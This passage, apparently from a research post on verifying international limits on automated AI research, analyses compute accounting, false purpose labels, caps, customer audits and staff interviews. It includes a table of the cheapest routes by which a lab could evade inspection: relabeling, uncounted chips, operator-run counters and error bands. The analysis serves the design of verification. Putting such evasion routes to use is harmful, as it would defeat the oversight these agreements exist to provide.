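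The lab also has to record the reference honestly. Kimpson found that if training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector could miss one kind of hidden training completely while raising no alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the lab make the recordings. False alarms could also be a problem. The detector raised one during 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle time. At that rate, the imaginary lab's 20,000 accelerators would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day, although the test was too short to establish the real rate.

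These studies do limit the third step, which holds best for research that consists entirely of inference. Automated research usually includes experiments that train small models, and a lab that logged those experiments as customer service would risk contradicting the power readings. It would have to log them as permitted training instead, and the inspector would again have to work out what the computation was for.

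### Rules written in physical terms

The second step depends on how negotiators write the rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes compute allocation requirements, which restrict how a company divides its computation among different uses and therefore depend on purpose labels. A cap on a lab's total computation doesn't need those labels, because an hour of research and an hour of customer service count the same. Inspectors could enforce the cap by counting chips and making sure that some of them stay off.

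This would make enforcement much easier but would also stop permitted work. The agreement would have to cap the imaginary lab's total computation at 400,000 GPU-hours a month to guarantee, without knowing what any computation was for, that research stayed within that limit. The lab could then keep only about 560 of its 20,000 accelerators running, and would lose almost all of the 9 million hours it uses to serve customers.

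Under a looser cap of 10 million hours in total, the lab could continue all its research by turning customers away. Most labs would probably resist losing the revenue from customers, but a lab that expected research to give it a decisive lead might accept that. A cap on the total therefore sets a maximum for research but doesn't necessarily reduce the research a lab does now.

Negotiators could also restrict the equipment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second. Inspectors could see whether the fast cables were still there. Links 4,000 times slower would badly hamper training runs that span many racks. But the post notes that today's AI agents need to output only text, which takes little bandwidth. Agents that fit within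 a rack could continue their research much as before, so this rule would suit a limit on large training runs better than one on automated research.

A waiting period can similarly avoid the need for a purpose label if it bans all use of a new model. If a lab may sell access to the model but not use it for research for 90 days, the inspector has to know what each use was for. Under a full 90-day ban, any reply from the model would be a violation, and recomputation could help show which model wrote a reply, but customers would have to wait as well.

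Another option is to infer a computation's purpose from where it ran. An agreement could reserve one sealed group of machines for customers and let it receive requests only over monitored cables from outside the lab. The lab's own agents would have to run elsewhere, under a limit that inspectors could check by counting chips. An employee could still send research requests through the public service, but the lab could no longer relabel work done on its other machines as customer requests just by editing its log.

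If a cap on total computation exempts hospitals, safety research or customer service, a lab gains by using the exempt label, and the inspector again has to check what the computation was for. A rule that is easy to verify may also fail to serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that even perfect evidence of compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the concern behind it. A cap on total computation, for example, wouldn't stop a lab from making better use of the computation it still had.

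### What customers, samples and staff can add

If the rule does depend on purpose, inspectors can make a false label harder to sustain by collecting evidence from people who know what the work was for.

Paying customers know how much service they bought, so inspectors could pick some at random and ask them to confirm the amount for a given month. The answers would come from outside the lab, and the lab wouldn't know in advance whom the inspectors would ask. But free users have no invoices to compare. Suppose they account for 3 million of the imaginary lab's 9 million hours spent serving customers. If the lab logged 5 million hours for them instead, every paying customer's records would still match. Counting the traffic would help, provided the inspectors could also show that the requests came from real users.

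Customers' records also don't settle whether the service was itself automated AI research. A startup might use the lab's model to develop a better training method. The lab would truthfully log this as customer service, and the startup would truthfully confirm it. The parties to an agreement have to decide whether such work counts toward the lab's limit, the customer's limit or neither, and what happens if the lab owns part of the startup or later buys its results.

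Recomputing a sampled exchange can confirm that the recorded text is what the model received and wrote. Recomputation can't reveal what the exchange was for, but the text may. Cankaya prefers text to other technical evidence because it carries the most meaning. His design would let inspectors program the sealed environment to screen for different criteria. For example, a program there could read a sample of exchanges and report only how many appeared to be AI research.

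Such a program wouldn't need to be very accurate. If the imaginary lab logs its 2 million hidden hours as customer service, they make up 18% of the 11 million hours under that label. Suppose inspectors draw 3,000 exchanges in proportion to the hours each one used, and the program correctly flags only one in ten of the research exchanges and wrongly flags one in 100 of the customers' exchanges. It would flag about 79 exchanges in the false log, compared with about 30, give or take 5 or so, in an honest one.

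However, that comparison requires inspectors to know how many customer exchanges normally look like AI research. Many customers build AI products, so the lab could say it has an unusual number of such customers. Inspectors could then ask the customers named in the log whether they sent the flagged requests. This wouldn't work for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because the lab keeps no transcripts of their exchanges.

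Employees may know what a computation was for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on-site, question employees about their work and look at research projects. It also suggests that AI systems could search large amounts of company data for possible violations, which people would then review. It would allow the company's own agents to do this search, but an inspector would have reason to prefer a system that the company doesn't control.

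Interviews can expose inconsistencies between people's accounts as well as between records, but how well they work depends partly on how many people know the truth. Suppose 20 of a lab's 200 researchers know that some of the "customer service" is really research. If inspectors interview 10 of the 200 at random, they have about a 66% chance of choosing at least one who knows. If only four know, the chance is about 19%. Even then, someone who knows would still have to tell the inspectors the truth.

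Automation may reduce the number of witnesses. A project that once took 20 researchers might need only four people to direct the agents, so the restricted work may be the work that the fewest employees can describe. The agents' instructions and reports could partly make up for this if the lab has to keep them and an outsider holds hashes of them made at the time.

### Work that serves both purposes

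Sometimes the label is accurate but incomplete. A customer asks a model to solve a difficult programming problem, the model solves it, and the lab later uses the exchange to train the next model. The computation served a customer and also produced training data, though the lab may not have decided to train on the exchange until weeks later.

*notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a broader version of this problem. It considers allowing labs to run inference on approved models, since that may pose little danger, but raises the concern that enough inference could produce very good training data for a more capable model. Even a perfect check that a lab ran only approved models would not detect this.

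VCAD counts such exchanges as capabilities work, even if the lab trains only on a paraphrase. Dean and Larsen argue that the exact boundary matters less than preventing a company from using computation outside the restricted category to improve its models very much. This rule makes a false "customer service" label less useful for anything the lab hopes to learn from, but inspectors have to find out what happened to the output afterward.

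They could look for it in the training data. If the lab deposits hashes of its training data while it trains a model, a program in the sealed environment could compare samples of that data with stored customer exchanges. The program would find exact copies easily and paraphrases less easily, but it would find nothing if employees had merely read the exchanges and learned from them.

Other work has two purposes from the start. An evaluation may show both whether a model is dangerous and which of its skills need more training. A faster method of running models reduces the cost of serving customers and also lets the lab's agents do more research with the same chips. Both purposes are real, so no further record of the computation could rule one out. The agreement therefore needs a rule for shared work, such as counting all of it toward the cap. That would be easier than judging intentions, but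 it would restrict some safety work and product improvements along with the research it was meant to limit.

### When another weakness is cheaper

Besides the purpose label, the main candidates for the weakest link are uncounted computation, instruments that the operator runs, and the error band. Which is easiest to exploit depends mostly on the rule.

| Rule | Likely cheapest route for a violator | Reason |
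|---|---|---|
| Cap on automated research, with counted chips and independent meters | False purpose label | The physical records can all stay true |
| Cap on total computation, or an order to switch chips off | Uncounted computation | A different label wouldn't reduce the total |
| Limit on training that inspectors check with the chips' own counters | Operator-run instruments | One party controls both the work and the readings |
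| A fixed limit that is small compared with a lab's fleet | Error band | The violation may need no false measurement at all |

To run its 2 million hidden hours on uncounted chips, the imaginary lab could buy about 2,800 accelerators for $112 million, at $40,000 each, or rent the time for about $4 million and keep the rental out of its accounts. If it changes a purpose label instead, it doesn't need to buy or rent anything, because it already has the chips and the inspector has already counted them. Under a cap on total computation, relabeling would be useless and the lab would have to pay for uncounted chips. Uncounted chips could also be the cheapest way to hide the hours under a cap on research, if inspectors could check labels reliably but had no good inventory of chips.

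If a rule otherwise relies on physical evidence, instruments run by the operator are its weakest link. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that inspectors would need before they could trust a chip's counters: a tamper-resistant way to read them, signatures that prevent anyone from substituting or replaying old readings, and a secure check that the monitoring software is genuine. If an agreement limited training but relied on unprotected counters, a lab could falsify the readings without changing any purpose label. Giving inspectors their own meters would prevent this, but someone would have to install and guard them.

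A lab can hide a violation within the error band if the violation is small enough relative to its fleet. A 5% band at the imaginary lab covers 720,000 GPU-hours a month, about a third of the 2 million it hid, so the lab would need another way to hide the rest. With a fleet of a million accelerators and the same 5% band, the lab could leave all 2 million out of the log. An inspector would then have no false label to find, and customers' records and recomputed samples of logged jobs would agree with the log. Employees who worked on the research would still know about it.
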